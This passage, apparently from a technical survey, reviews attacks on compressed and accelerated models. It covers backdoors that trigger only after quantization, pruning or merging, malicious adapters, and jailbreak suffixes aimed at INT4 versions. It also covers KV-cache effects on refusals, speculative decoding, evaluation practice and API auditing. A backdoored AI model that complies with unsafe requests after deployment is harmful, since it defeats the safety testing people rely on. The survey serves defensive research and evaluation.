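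The attacks were meant to make models comply with unsafe requests, insert the word "McDonald" into answers, or switch to Chinese after a secret phrase. Across four models and 13 transformations, they succeeded at least 20% of the time in 137 of 156 settings. Before any transformation, the success rate was at most 6%. The 20% threshold is low, so the 137 settings include both near-certain successes and fairly weak ones. The table lists settings in which the word-insertion attack mostly failed, with a similar setting for comparison. The model is Llama-3.1-8B unless the table names another.

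| Weak setting | Success | Similar setting | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ quantization, 8-bit | 3% | GPTQ, 3-bit | 99% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit, calibrated on the C4 text collection | 16% | Calibrated on other texts | 82–95% |
| Wanda pruning, 10% of weights | 2% | Wanda, 30% of weights | 98% |
| Layer removal with ShortGPT or LaCo | 5% | The same tools, unsafe requests | 80–95% |
| TIES merging, Qwen3-4B | 1% | TIES merging, Llama-3.1-8B | 46% |
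| GGUF 4-bit quantization, Qwen3-4B | 10% | GGUF 4-bit, Llama-3.1-8B | 92% |
| LLM-Pruner, not included in training | 15% | Five other compression tools not included in training | 96–99% |

Training had to include several transformations for the attack to work across them. A model trained only with simulated quantization inserted the word 83% of the time after 4-bit quantization in the NF4 format, but never after pruning or merging. However, combining transformations made the attack less effective against dropped layers. With ShortGPT, the combined attack had a 5% success rate, compared with 74% for an attack trained only against dropped layers.

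*Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments Only Requires a Disguised Adapter* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who controls only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises a model for one task. The victim adds it to a trusted model, tests the combination at full precision, and then quantizes the trusted model for use. The attacker trains the adapter to respond to the rounding errors that quantization introduces. The attacks made a content filter pass prohibited requests, a financial classifier label negative text as neutral, and a tool-using model call the wrong function.

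For each task, a single adapter trained against five 4-bit quantization methods succeeded 48% to 100% of the time on those methods. At full precision, its success rate was within about one percentage point of a benign adapter's. Adapters trained against NF4 alone succeeded at least 92% of the time on NF4 but at most 43% of the time on the other four methods.

The adapters were less reliable with settings the attacker had not prepared for. Changing the calibration data for GPTQ cut success on the content filter from 48% to as little as 25%. Li and colleagues reduced this problem by randomly altering the direction of the simulated rounding errors during training. For the financial task, this raised average success on unfamiliar settings from 43% to 75%. With an 8-bit method, success was only 12% to 16%, compared with up to 7% for honest adapters.

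How the victim assembled the model also mattered. The table gives average success over the five methods.

| Task | Only the trusted model quantized | Model and adapter quantized separately | Merged, then quantized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter | 75% | 77% | 54% |
| Financial text | 99% | 98% | 43% |
| Function calls | 94% | 94% | 63% |

Merging first is not a dependable defence, because the results vary widely around the averages. On function calls, the attack's success rate fell to 1.6% with a quantization method called AWQ but stayed at 98.4% with simple rounding.

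Both attacks were weak under mild compression, such as 8-bit numbers or 10% pruning. This is unsurprising, since the released version has to behave well and a mildly compressed copy is almost the same model.

Defenders in this situation are better off testing their configuration than hiding it. Li and colleagues ran labelled examples through the adapter before and after quantization and rejected it if quantization made too many correct decisions wrong. The test caught malicious adapters in at least 99% of trials and rejected benign ones in at most 4%. But for two of the three tasks, it allowed errors in up to half of any group of examples, so an attack on a rarer kind of input could go undetected.

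### What carries over to attackers who control only the input

These success rates are for an attacker who supplies the model's weights and can adjust millions of numbers in advance. They do not apply to someone who can only alter an image or a prompt, because that attacker has to stay within a perturbation budget and fool a model that somebody else trained.

The supplier needs f and r to behave differently, because f must pass inspection, whereas the input attacker can succeed even if the same input fools both. Mild compression therefore defeats the supplier but helps the input attacker, because inputs computed on f will probably work on r with little or no adjustment.

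The method should carry over to other implementations better than the numbers. Zhan and colleagues did not need each quantizer's exact rounding rules because noise of about the right size was usually enough. An input attacker facing an unknown approximate multiplier could similarly compute x′ against many random error patterns of plausible size and bias. It is an open question whether this would work, because a multiplier's errors depend on the input in ways that random noise may not imitate. The evidence for hedged inputs is strongest for a short list of known number formats.

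### Which secrets buy time

Concealing which public engine, GPU and number format a deterministic system uses gives almost no protection if outsiders can query the system and know its weights. About a hundred prompts may reveal the engine and the GPU. If a standard preprocessor is concealed, an attacker needs a few hundred queries to identify it. If nobody can query the system, these details stay secret longer, but an attacker can design an attack to work across the common number formats by adding a modest amount of extra noise.

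Random sampling and query limits delay the attacker, who then needs thousands of queries instead of a hundred and has to use several accounts. The length of the delay depends on whether anyone notices the traffic.

A proprietary design inside a hosted service is the hardest of these secrets to extract, because attackers have no reference copy to compare it with. The design can stay secret for years if the operator never sells or rents out the hardware. Even then, secrecy does not stop attackers from optimising inputs by querying the system.

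## Language models served in compressed or accelerated form

Someone has to read a language model's reply to decide whether an attack worked, whereas a classifier's label can be checked against the correct one. In most of the experiments below, the attacker sends a harmful request and tries to get the model to comply instead of refusing. No L∞ budget applies to text, so the attacker can usually add any words. Here f is the released model, normally in bfloat16 (BF16), and r is the version that a server runs.

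### How testers judge an attack on text

The simplest judge is a program that searches the reply for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and counts the attack as a success if it finds none, so it also counts nonsensical replies that contain no such phrase. The usual alternative is a second language model that judges from the request and the reply whether the reply does what the attacker asked. Model judges also make mistakes, so some researchers compare them with people. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, found that their judge matched the settled human labels about as well as two human labellers matched each other, with kappa scores, which correct for chance agreement, of 0.86 and 0.89.

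Text generation can also magnify a small numerical difference. A model generates one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. If rounding changes the first word of a reply from "I" to "Sure", the rest of the reply continues from that word, and a refusal can become compliance. A similar error later in the reply might only swap one synonym for another.

### Which optimisations preserve the output by design

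Weight quantization stores the model's weights with fewer bits. The key-value (KV) cache stores intermediate results for the preceding text so that the model does not have to recompute them for every new token. Cache compression shrinks the cache by rounding its entries or discarding some of them. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large target model checks them in a single pass.

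| Optimisation | Intended relation to the original model's output |
|---|---|
| Weight quantization | Approximately the same |
| Cache compression | Approximately the same |
| Exact speculative decoding | The same, apart from rounding |
| Lossy speculative decoding | Approximately the same |

The approximate methods do not guarantee that a model will still refuse what it refused before. Their designers mostly check speed, accuracy and general text quality, so testers have to measure the effect on refusals.

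### Refusals after weight quantization

*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) compared Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in BF16 with three quantized versions: 8-bit integers (INT8), 4-bit integers (INT4) and AWQ, a method that accounts for the model's typical activations. A larger language model judged 300 replies per test.

| Test | What the rate counts | BF16 | INT8 | AWQ | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
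| InFoBench | Clear instructions followed | 83.33% | 80.33% | 77.67% | 82.33% |
| WildChat | Ordinary user requests met | 66.00% | 62.67% | 62.33% | 57.67% |
| DeceptionBench | Deceptive replies | 42.67% | 47.00% | 45.33% | 53.67% |
| SORRY-Bench | Harmful requests fulfilled | 14.67% | 13.33% | 11.00% | 19.00% |

The paper calls this uneven pattern "jagged robustness". The INT4 model followed clear instructions almost as well as the original but gave 33 more deceptive replies out of 300. The evidence on harmful requests is weaker, because the INT4 model fulfilled only 13 more of them than the original, which could easily be chance in a single run, and the AWQ model fulfilled fewer. Multiple-choice tests would not have revealed the problem, since the INT4 model's score on a truthfulness test hardly changed.

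A judge's scores can be misleading, as they may be for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Its judged rate of fulfilling harmful requests rose from 56.67% in BF16 to 77.56% in INT4, an increase of 94 replies out of 450. But a separate check found that 42% of the INT4 replies were highly repetitive. The two INT4 figures add up to more than 100%, so at least 88 replies were both highly repetitive and judged compliant. Much of the apparent loss of safety may therefore come from the model producing less coherent text.

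### One suffix, two versions of the model

Agnihotri and colleagues then tested an aware attacker, who controls only the input but has the unmodified weights and knows how the server quantizes them. The attacker looks for a single text suffix that can be added to any harmful request so that the full model refuses and the INT4 model complies. Roughly, the search rewards a suffix when the INT4 model begins its reply by agreeing and penalises it when the full model does.

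The INT4 software provides no gradients, so the researchers computed them on a BF16 copy whose weights they had set to the exact values the INT4 model uses. This approach is similar to BPDA. They ran all the final tests on the real INT4 model.

They built the suffix with 24 requests and tested it on 426 others. As a control, they ran both models on the same 426 requests without the suffix. The table gives the share of replies each judge counted as compliant.

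| Judge | Suffix | BF16 | INT4 | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | No | 35.92% | 44.13% | 8.22 |
| Language model | Yes | 32.63% | 46.24% | 13.62 |
| Refusal phrases | No | 38.26% | 46.24% | 7.98 |
| Refusal phrases | Yes | 44.60% | 80.05% | 35.45 |

The attack suffix produced 144 more compliant replies from the INT4 model according to the phrase count, but only 9 more according to the model judge. Most of the extra replies opened with an agreement to help but contained nothing harmful, which is unsurprising because the search rewarded only an agreeable opening.

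Adding the suffix reduced the full model's harmful replies from 153 to 139, so a tester with only that model might have dismissed the suffix as harmless. The INT4 model gave 197 harmful replies to the same inputs, 58 more than the full model. However, 35 of those 58 were already there without the suffix, so testing the full model alone would also have missed a difference that required no attack.

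The suffix exists, but it is much weaker than the 80% figure suggests. The full BF16 model did not reliably refuse either, and still fulfilled about a third of the requests. The two versions did react differently to the suffix on a sample of 64 requests. The number of INT4 replies that opened with "Sure" rose from 2 to 37, because the INT4 model tended to treat the suffix as a formatting instruction. The number of BF16 replies that opened with a refusal rose from 14 to 33.

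The experiment does not measure how much an attacker gains from knowing about the quantization. Measuring this would require two more suffixes, one computed on the full model and replayed on the INT4 model, and one computed on the INT4 model without requiring the full model to refuse. That requirement makes the attacker's task harder and is useful mainly if someone screens inputs with the full model. Agnihotri and colleagues also tested only one model family, without repeated runs or confidence intervals, and did not look for suffixes that fool only the full model.

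The result also depends heavily on the judge. The BF16 model fulfilled 14.67% of SORRY-Bench requests in the first test and 35.92% in this one. The researchers attribute the difference to a change of judge model, although the first test also included five examples before each request.

### A separate suffix for each request

Their method resembles PrecisionDiff, a testing tool that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*. PrecisionDiff also looks for text that one version refuses and the other accepts, but it makes a new suffix for every request. The researchers used 50 harmful requests and greedy decoding.

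| Model | BF16 refuses, FP16 complies | BF16 refuses, INT16 complies | INT16 refuses, INT8 complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guanaco 7B | 78% | 84% | 100% |
| Llama-2 7B | 68% | 64% | 98% |
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 94% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | 94% | 91.5% | 100% |
| Average | 84.0% | 83.4% | 99.5% |

When both copies ran in the same precision, their outputs matched bit for bit, so the disagreements come from the number formats. The FP16 and BF16 copies disagree surprisingly often under attack, given that both formats are standard 16-bit ones and few people would think of one as a compressed form of the other.

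These rates measure how often PrecisionDiff can make two versions disagree, not whether FP16 is less safe than BF16. In a shorter search, the tool found, 62% to 92% of the time, requests that BF16 refused and FP16 accepted. It found the reverse 52% to 72% of the time. For Llama-2, the reverse was slightly more common. The tool finds inputs close to the boundary between refusing and complying.

A standard suffix search on the FP16 model alone produced disagreements between the two versions for 50% of requests on Vicuna and 8% on Llama-2, compared with 72% and 68% for PrecisionDiff with the same search limit. An input that fools both versions counts as a failure here, so the 8% doesn't show that the standard search failed to jailbreak Llama-2.

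Wang and colleagues judge a reply by checking its opening sentence for refusal phrases. Given how much counting phrases exaggerated the effect of the INT4 suffix, the share of disagreements with an actually harmful reply is probably lower than the table suggests. Finding a suffix for one request is also much easier than finding a single suffix that works on hundreds, which may explain why the universal attack had such a modest effect.

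All these attackers change only the prompt. Zahran, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2025) studied attackers who can instead flip bits in the stored weights, and found that 8-bit formats made the attack harder (*On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks*).

### Discarding part of the cache

In a long conversation, the KV cache can take up more memory than anything else. One way to shrink it is eviction, which keeps the entries for tokens that have received the most attention and discards the rest. In *AnchorKV*, Ni and Lao (2026) measured how eviction affects refusals in Llama-3.1-8B, using a method called FastKV that let only a quarter of the tokens through to the model's later layers. The adversarial prompts came from AdvPrompter, a language model trained to write them, and the results are averages over ten random seeds.

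| Source of the attack | Success, full cache | Success, compressed cache |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 44.0% | 50.6% |
| Transferred from Mistral-NeMo | 29.9% | 63.2% |

The transferred attack's success rate more than doubled, so compression made this model look easier to fool, whereas the approximate multiplier made classifiers look harder to fool. This change was hard to predict from ordinary performance, because the average score on LongBench, a set of 16 tasks with long inputs, fell only from 49.23 to 47.64.

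Ni and Lao suggest that a jailbreak prompt's misleading framing attracts most of the attention, so the engine discards the harmful words and the later layers receive too little of them to trigger a refusal. That could happen, but losing those words might also leave the model unable to answer the harmful request. Their judge checks only for refusal phrases, so it would count an irrelevant reply as a successful attack.

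Ni and Lao's own remedy, AnchorKV, also fits poorly with the explanation that losing harmful words causes the jailbreaks. AnchorKV scores each token by how closely its cache entry resembles those of harmful prompts, and makes the engine more likely to discard high-scoring tokens. Under that explanation, this should make jailbreaks succeed more often. At a moderate setting, however, their success rate fell from 68% to 13%, while the LongBench score dropped by about one point. The success rate rose to 78% only at an extreme setting. These figures come from one seed, and Ni and Lao report no attack designed against AnchorKV.

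### Rounding the cache

Xu and colleagues studied cache quantization, which keeps every token's entries but stores them with fewer bits. They sent harmful requests without optimised suffixes to eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They then took the requests that a model refused with a 16-bit cache and measured the share it complied with after quantization.

No bit width was safe for every model. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B complied with 15.2% of the requests it had previously refused, and Qwen-2.5-7B with 90.3%. Gemma-2-9B kept nearly all its refusals at 3 bits but lost 91.8% of them at 2 bits. Qwen also became very bad at predicting ordinary text, so its failure would be hard to overlook. Mistral's would be easy to miss because its perplexity, the standard measure of prediction error, rose only 3%.

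They trace the problem to how a quantizer chooses its steps. A few components of the cache entries have much larger ranges than the rest. If all the components share one scale, the large ones make the steps coarse, and the smaller ones lose most of their detail. In some models, the information that triggers a refusal is in those smaller components. Giving each component its own scale restores many refusals in those models, but it helps less in models where the large components carry that information.

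The effect also appeared in ordinary serving software. An 8-bit floating-point cache in vLLM, a widely used inference engine, turned 30.3% of Qwen's refusals into compliance, and a more precise 8-bit format turned 7.1%. This measure counts only changes from refusal to compliance, so random changes would raise it even if the total number of refusals stayed the same. Random changes matter little for a figure as large as 90.3%, but they could account for part of the 7.1%.

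### Why exact speculative decoding is different

At temperature zero, the target model accepts a token proposed by the draft model only if it would have chosen that token itself. At the first mismatch, it substitutes its own choice, and the draft model continues from there. The first token of the reply is therefore the one the target model would have generated alone, and so is each later token, because it follows the same prefix. This holds even if the draft model is poor, though generation is then slower.

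A similar guarantee holds when the model picks tokens at random. Let p(x) be the draft model's probability for token x and q(x) the target's. The target accepts a proposed x with probability min(1, q(x)/p(x)). After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens that the draft had made too unlikely, in proportion to max(q(x) − p(x), 0). The total probability of writing x is then

min(p(x), q(x)) + max(q(x) − p(x), 0) = q(x)

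which is what the target would have used alone. For example, suppose the draft gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 and the target gives it 0.3. The target accepts a proposed "Sure" half the time, which brings its probability down to 0.3.

Rounding is the exception, because the engine may use different kernels to check several tokens in one pass than to generate one at a time.

### Testing for no difference

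Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, tested this guarantee in vLLM. The main comparison covered three pairs of small Llama and Qwen models, with targets of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Of 2,859 replies, 2,592 (90.66%) were identical byte for byte with and without speculative decoding. Only 10 of the 267 differing replies changed category on a safety test.

The most informative experiment used a draft model that Kadadekar had trained to prefer harmful answers. On its own, this model refused 2% of harmful requests, compared with 93% for the normal draft. When it drafted for the unmodified target, all 4,006 replies were identical to those produced with the normal draft, as the argument above predicts. This is good evidence that the software implements the check correctly.

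The study adds 48,072 samples to its main comparison. Of these, 44,066 come from matched configurations, and the other 4,006 come from a 70-billion-parameter target that Kadadekar never ran without speculative decoding, so they cannot show whether speculative decoding changed anything. The total also overstates the variety of the evidence, because it consists of 12 runs of 4,006 samples, and each run reuses the same 953 prompts with different settings. Most of those runs gave identical replies, so repeating them added little.

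Kadadekar used an equivalence test because failing to find a difference does not show that two systems are equivalent. The test checks whether the data rule out a difference of 3 percentage points or more in either direction. In the main comparison, 25 of 27 tests passed. In the other two, both scores were 100%, and the usual formula for the margin of error does not work in that case.

Some of the reported passes are hard to reproduce, so the byte-for-byte comparisons are better evidence. The study's worked example has 100 requests per group and a refusal rate of 79%. If the groups are treated as separate, the 90% confidence interval is about ±9.5 points, far too wide to rule out a 3-point difference. Pairing the replies prompt by prompt could narrow the interval enough. However, the study also lists as a pass one comparison of FP16 with BF16 that had an observed difference of 2.7 points.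 Even with pairing, that pass would require nearly 8,000 pairs of replies, and the whole run for each pair of models had 4,006 samples.

In the same run, switching from FP16 to BF16 left only 36% to 53% of the replies identical, according to the detailed results (the abstract gives these figures as the share that changed), but safety scores moved by less than 3 points. PrecisionDiff made the same two formats disagree on 84% of its requests because it searched for inputs near the boundary. Kadadekar used fixed prompts, so the results show how often ordinary inputs are affected but not what an attacker could find.

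An exact method such as speculative decoding also preserves any faults in the target model. When Xu and colleagues used Qwen with a 4-bit cache as the target, its refusal rate fell from 63.2% to zero, while the speed and the share of accepted tokens looked normal. Cache quantization, not the draft model, had damaged the target, and speculative decoding reproduced the damaged behavior.

### When the check is relaxed

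Lossy speculative decoding runs faster by accepting some tokens that the exact check would reject. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six such methods on two 8-billion-parameter targets, with attackers who did not know the decoding settings. It scored each method by the share of the target's advantage over its draft model that the method kept, where 1 means the method performed like the target and 0 means it performed like the draft.

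| Test | Qwen3, exact | Qwen3, lossy | Llama 3, exact | Llama 3, lossy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks | 1.019 | 0.782 | 0.909 | 0.682 |
| Resisting prompt injection | 0.915 | 0.700 | 0.983 | 0.755 |
| Writing code | 0.947 | 0.874 | 0.933 | 0.814 |
| Solving maths problems | 1.000 | 0.932 | 0.976 | 0.915 |

The lossy figures are averages over the six methods and a range of settings, from cautious to aggressive, so an operator's choice could do better or worse. The exact columns serve as a control. They differ from 1 by up to 9% even though the method should change nothing, which suggests how much of each lossy result might be noise. The drop from exact to lossy is still larger for both kinds of attack than for code or maths.

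Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute this to the first few tokens, which largely determine whether a reply refuses or complies. A stricter check on those tokens alone reduced attack success by up to 92.4% and kept 99.8% of the speed gain.

### Small open models and large proprietary ones

The success rates in these studies come mainly from open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, several of which are two or three years old. Wang and colleagues say nobody has yet checked whether their results hold for proprietary models. Such models may refuse by wider margins, and a hosted service may have separate filters that would catch a harmful reply.

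Xu and colleagues have the best evidence on how model size affects refusals under compression. Mistral-Small, with 24 billion parameters, kept its refusals with a 4-bit cache that had weakened the 7-billion-parameter version, but Qwen-2.5-72B lost 98.4% of its refusals at 2 bits. A larger model may tolerate more compression, but size alone did not prevent this loss.

The two suffix searches also need gradients from both versions of the model. Someone attacking a proprietary service has neither set of weights, even if they can work out from its replies which inference engine it uses. But quantization alone increases harmful replies, which would help them without any search.

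The argument for exact speculative decoding applies to any model, regardless of its size or owner. Google, for example, reports using speculative decoding for the AI summaries in its search results. If Google's check is exact, a poorly trained draft model should not make those summaries less safe.

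## What a fair evaluation requires

The experiments on approximate chips and compressed language models are hard to compare because researchers attacked different versions of their models, put very different amounts of effort into the attacks, and sometimes left out basic details such as the number of test inputs. The procedure below draws heavily on the checklist by Carlini and colleagues, who warn against following any such list mechanically and note that some of the strongest defences known in 2019 did not satisfy every item.

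1. State the claim and the function it concerns. "The classifier keeps 60% accuracy under attack" could refer to f, an emulator or a phone. "The 8-bit version on this phone keeps 60% accuracy when an attacker changes each pixel by at most 0.03" can only refer to the phone.
2. Record the implementation: the hardware, the engine and its version, the number formats, the batch size and any source of randomness. Check the formats on the running system, because an engine set to 8-bit arithmetic may run some layers at higher precision.
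3. State what the attacker knows, what they can access, how many queries they can make and how far they can change the input. A limit on queries can be realistic, but a limit on computing time rarely is. As Carlini and colleagues point out, few attackers could run 100 iterations of an attack but not 1,000.
4. Compute attacks on f and on r, and test each set of inputs on both.
5. Attack r in other ways: replay inputs that fool f by a wide margin, query r for labels or scores, and use surrogate gradients. If r is random, first fix the randomness and check that the attack succeeds, then restore it and average over the draws. An attack that fails even against one fixed draw is probably faulty.
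6. For each test input, take the worst result on r. An input counts towards robust accuracy only if r classified it correctly under every attack.
7. Run the sanity checks for masked gradients, and try any new attack on a model that is known to be weak.
8. Report the uncertainty, the ordinary accuracy and the attack settings, and publish the code, including any emulator. Carlini and colleagues mention that the researchers who re-tested the ICLR 2018 defences spent five times longer re-implementing them than attacking them.

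### An example with all four combinations

The numbers in this example are invented. A company runs an image classifier on an approximate chip and tests it on 1,000 images, with an L∞ budget of 0.03. Without an attack, the exact network f and the chip r each classify 80% of the images correctly. The table gives their robust accuracy.

| Attack computed on | Tested on f | Tested on r |
|---|---|---|
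| f | 50% | 70% |
| r | 66% | 48% |

The company then adds the attacks from step 5 and takes the worst result for each image. The direct attack had left 480 images correctly classified on the chip, but at least one other attack succeeds on 40 of these. That leaves 440 images, or 44%.

The company should report 44% as the chip's robust accuracy. Reporting 70% would overstate it by 26 points, because that figure applies only to an attacker who never adapts to the chip. The 50% figure is closer to 44%, but only by coincidence, since it describes f rather than the chip.

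Averaging the attacks would also be a mistake, because an attacker needs only one that works. Even the strongest single attack gives 48%, which is 4 points too high, although Carlini and colleagues say the two figures are often close in practice. The 44% is only an upper limit.

In the table, each version is easy to fool with inputs computed on it and harder to fool with inputs computed on the other, so the two are about equally weak but have partly different adversarial examples. The bottom-left figure matters if an attacker could buy the cheap device and use it to prepare attacks on a full-precision server.

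Rehman and Shafique filled in all four combinations for EEGNet, one of their brain-signal decoders, at a budget of 0.005.

| Attack computed on | Tested at full precision | Tested in simulated INT8 |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 22.83% | 22.78% |
| Simulated INT8 | 22.92% | 22.57% |

Here a replay test would have overstated robustness by only 0.2 points, but measuring that gap required the direct attack. The researchers also checked in a pilot test whether more steps would strengthen PGD, and robust accuracy was the same (37.36%) with 10, 20 and 50 steps. They used only gradient attacks, so a query attack might still lower the figures.

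### A fair baseline

In the invented example, f scored 50% and r scored 44%, but the chip faced more attacks, so these scores don't show that the chip lowers robustness by 6 points. If the company ran an equally varied set of attacks on f and took the worst result for each image, f might score 46%, and the difference would be 2 points.

A fair comparison uses the same weights, perturbation budget and test images for the exact and approximate versions of the model. If the approximate version needs fine-tuning, the exact one should get the same amount. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of the arithmetic with that of the extra training.

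The two versions should also be equally accurate without an attack. Otherwise the less accurate one can look more robust, as the heavily pruned EEGNet did. If the approximate version is less accurate, the tester should report both versions' accuracy with and without the attack, and should not claim a gain in robustness just because the attack lowered the approximate version's accuracy by less.

Equal effort is the hardest condition to meet when r is slow. A tester who runs 1,000 steps on f and 40 on r gives r an advantage. They can instead compare the two at 40 steps each and report the 1,000-step result for f separately. Comparisons with figures from other papers also need to account for attack strength. If a defence claimed 99% accuracy and a later attack reduced it to 80%, Carlini and colleagues say that new work should be compared with the 80%.

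Another useful control is to switch the emulator to exact multiplication and leave the rest of its code unchanged. The attack should then work as well as it does on f. If it doesn't, something other than the approximation is blocking it.

### Slow emulators and small samples

A direct attack can take days per image when r exists only as an emulator. But because each image is scored by its worst result, the tester can stop attacking an image once any attack has fooled r. In the invented example, r gets 300 of the 1,000 images wrong after the replays, so the company needs to run the slow attacks on only the other 700. It can still estimate the success rate of the direct attack alone by running it on a random sample of all 1,000 images.

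If this is still too slow, the tester should cut the number of images before the number of iterations, because the tester can calculate how much a smaller sample widens the margin of error, but not how much an unfinished attack overstates robustness.

The emulator also needs testing. An 8-bit multiplier has only 65,536 pairs of operands, so a tester can compare every product with the hardware's. Even if all the products match, the chip may add them in a different order or round differently between layers, so the tester should also compare the values after each layer and the final labels, using both ordinary and attacked inputs.

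Comparing overall accuracy is not a strict enough test of an emulator, because its disagreements with the hardware on individual inputs can cancel out, as they did between Rehman and Shafique's simulation and their device. After the attacks, the tester should run all the resulting inputs on the hardware, including those that failed on the emulator, and count only the hardware results.

A small sample can disprove a strong claim much more easily than it can support one. The table uses the Wilson interval, a standard formula for a percentage's uncertainty that works reasonably well for small samples.

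| Images still correct under attack | Observed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 10% | 3% to 30% |
| 17 of 20 | 85% | 64% to 95% |
| 440 of 1,000 | 44% | 41% to 47% |

If only 2 of 20 randomly chosen images survive the attack, a claim of 70% robust accuracy is almost certainly false. If 17 survive, the robust accuracy could still be far below 64%, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, because the interval accounts for the random choice of images but not for the possibility that a better attack exists.

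Comparing two versions image by image gives a more precise result than treating them as separate samples. Suppose that in the invented example 80 images survive only on f and 60 only on r. The 95% interval for the 2-point difference is then about −0.3 to 4.3 points, which includes zero, so the test does not show that the chip is less robust. Treating the results as separate samples would make the interval nearly twice as wide.

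Repeated runs do not always add independent evidence. Rehman and Shafique trained three copies of each model for each of nine people, but averaged the copies before their statistical tests, so the tests used nine observations instead of 27. In Kadadekar's study of speculative decoding, the main comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least about 7.4 to 8.3 percentage points for each pair of models, so a finding of "no significant difference" would, on its own, have been weak evidence that no difference existed.

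### When the evaluator does not know the implementation

Outside evaluators often know no more about a service than an unaware attacker does. Shanmugavelu and colleagues note that companies selling access to models often do not disclose which number format they use, what else runs on a GPU or how they divide the GPU among customers. An evaluator may have a model's published weights and still not know whether the service runs them faithfully.

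Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to check. The evaluator sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference copy of the model, and collects several random replies from each. They then compare every pair of replies to the same prompt by counting the positions at which the two have the same token (or the same character, if the service returns only text). The test statistic is

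D = average match within the reference replies + average match within the service's replies − 2 × average match between the two groups

If both systems produce replies with the same probabilities, D should be close to zero. If replies match in 12 places on average within each group but in only 9 between the groups, D is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To check whether a value is larger than chance would produce, the evaluator can calculate D for many pairs of samples that both come from the reference copy.

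In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten replies per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a change such as quantization. It was much worse at distinguishing half precision from single precision.

In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (addresses to which software sends requests) that offered four of Meta's Llama models. They accepted either single or half precision as faithful. Eleven endpoints gave replies that differed from those of Meta's published weights. The replies from one of these were about as far from the reference as those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model. Each test cost less than $1. Only two of the nine providers had disclosed optimisations that change a model's replies.

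One of the two, Together.ai, had disclosed quantization, yet its endpoints passed every test. Either the company did not quantize those endpoints or the test missed it. (Liang is a co-founder of the company, which the paper declares.)

A failed test shows that something differs, but it doesn't identify the difference or show that the endpoint is easier to attack. A pass is even weaker evidence, because the test uses ordinary prompts, whereas an attacker can search for unusual ones, as PrecisionDiff does. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to unofficial services claiming to offer well-known models, also cautions that a pass does not guarantee that a service is serving the model faithfully. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) cites an audit study that found output-based checks unreliable when a provider substitutes a quantized model or makes only a partial substitution.

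### What an outside evaluator needs

An evaluator who can only query the public service can still prove that it is vulnerable by finding attacks that work. If the model's weights are published, the evaluator can also compute attacks on them and replay those attacks against the service. But failed attacks are only weak evidence that the service is robust, so the evaluator should report the measured robust accuracy as an upper bound, along with the test date and the endpoint.

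To say more, evaluators need the implementation record from step 2, a copy of the service that will not change during the test, and permission to exceed the usual query limits. Query attacks need fewer queries if the service returns class scores or token probabilities. Surrogate-gradient attacks normally require the model's weights too. If the provider will not share the weights, it could run the evaluators' attack code on its own machines and return only the results.

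The evaluator also needs evidence that customers get the version that was tested. A provider could send an auditor's requests to a better version of the model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore lists resistance to dishonest providers among its three criteria for an audit, along with accuracy and a low number of queries. The audit also requires a certified reference model, which outsiders cannot obtain for a proprietary system unless the provider cooperates.

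Even an honest result may go out of date quickly. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. The probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the researchers compared averages over 24 requests before and after each point in time.

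The researchers found 37 suspected changes, or roughly one per endpoint every 14 months, and 34 of them affected models with published weights. Of the four providers they contacted, two did not reply and two said they could not share details, although one of these, Nebius AI, added that it makes changes regularly. The changes are unconfirmed, and at least one probably affected only how the service displayed tokens. The researchers may also have missed some changes because they set a high threshold for reporting one.

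At the quoted prices, hourly monitoring costs $0.14 a year per endpoint, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues. In experiments on open models, the cheaper method reliably detected the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights, whereas the older test needed half to be removed. But only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, returned the probabilities the cheaper method needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the output text. It uses prompts for which tiny changes to the model greatly alter the reply, and costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest text-only method.

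None of these monitors measures robustness. Their value is in telling an evaluator when a past result may no longer apply.

### When an update calls for a new test

Operators can also fail to notice that r has changed. In its September 2025 postmortem, Anthropic describes three overlapping faults in how it served its Claude models that summer:

- From 5 August, the system sent about 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change in how it shared out traffic later raised this to 16% in the worst hour.
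- A faulty setting, deployed on 25 August, occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, so a few users who wrote in English saw Thai characters in the reply.
- The approximate routine for finding the most probable tokens, called top-k, sometimes dropped the most probable one.

The approximate operation was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable tokens, where they would hardly matter. It had a fault that a temporary fix from December 2024 hid until engineers removed the fix. Whether the fault appeared depended on which operations ran before or after the approximate one, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. A tester who attaches such tools to r may therefore be testing a slightly different function.

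Anthropic's usual evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting. The company says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It replaced the approximate operation with an exact one, which was slightly slower, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

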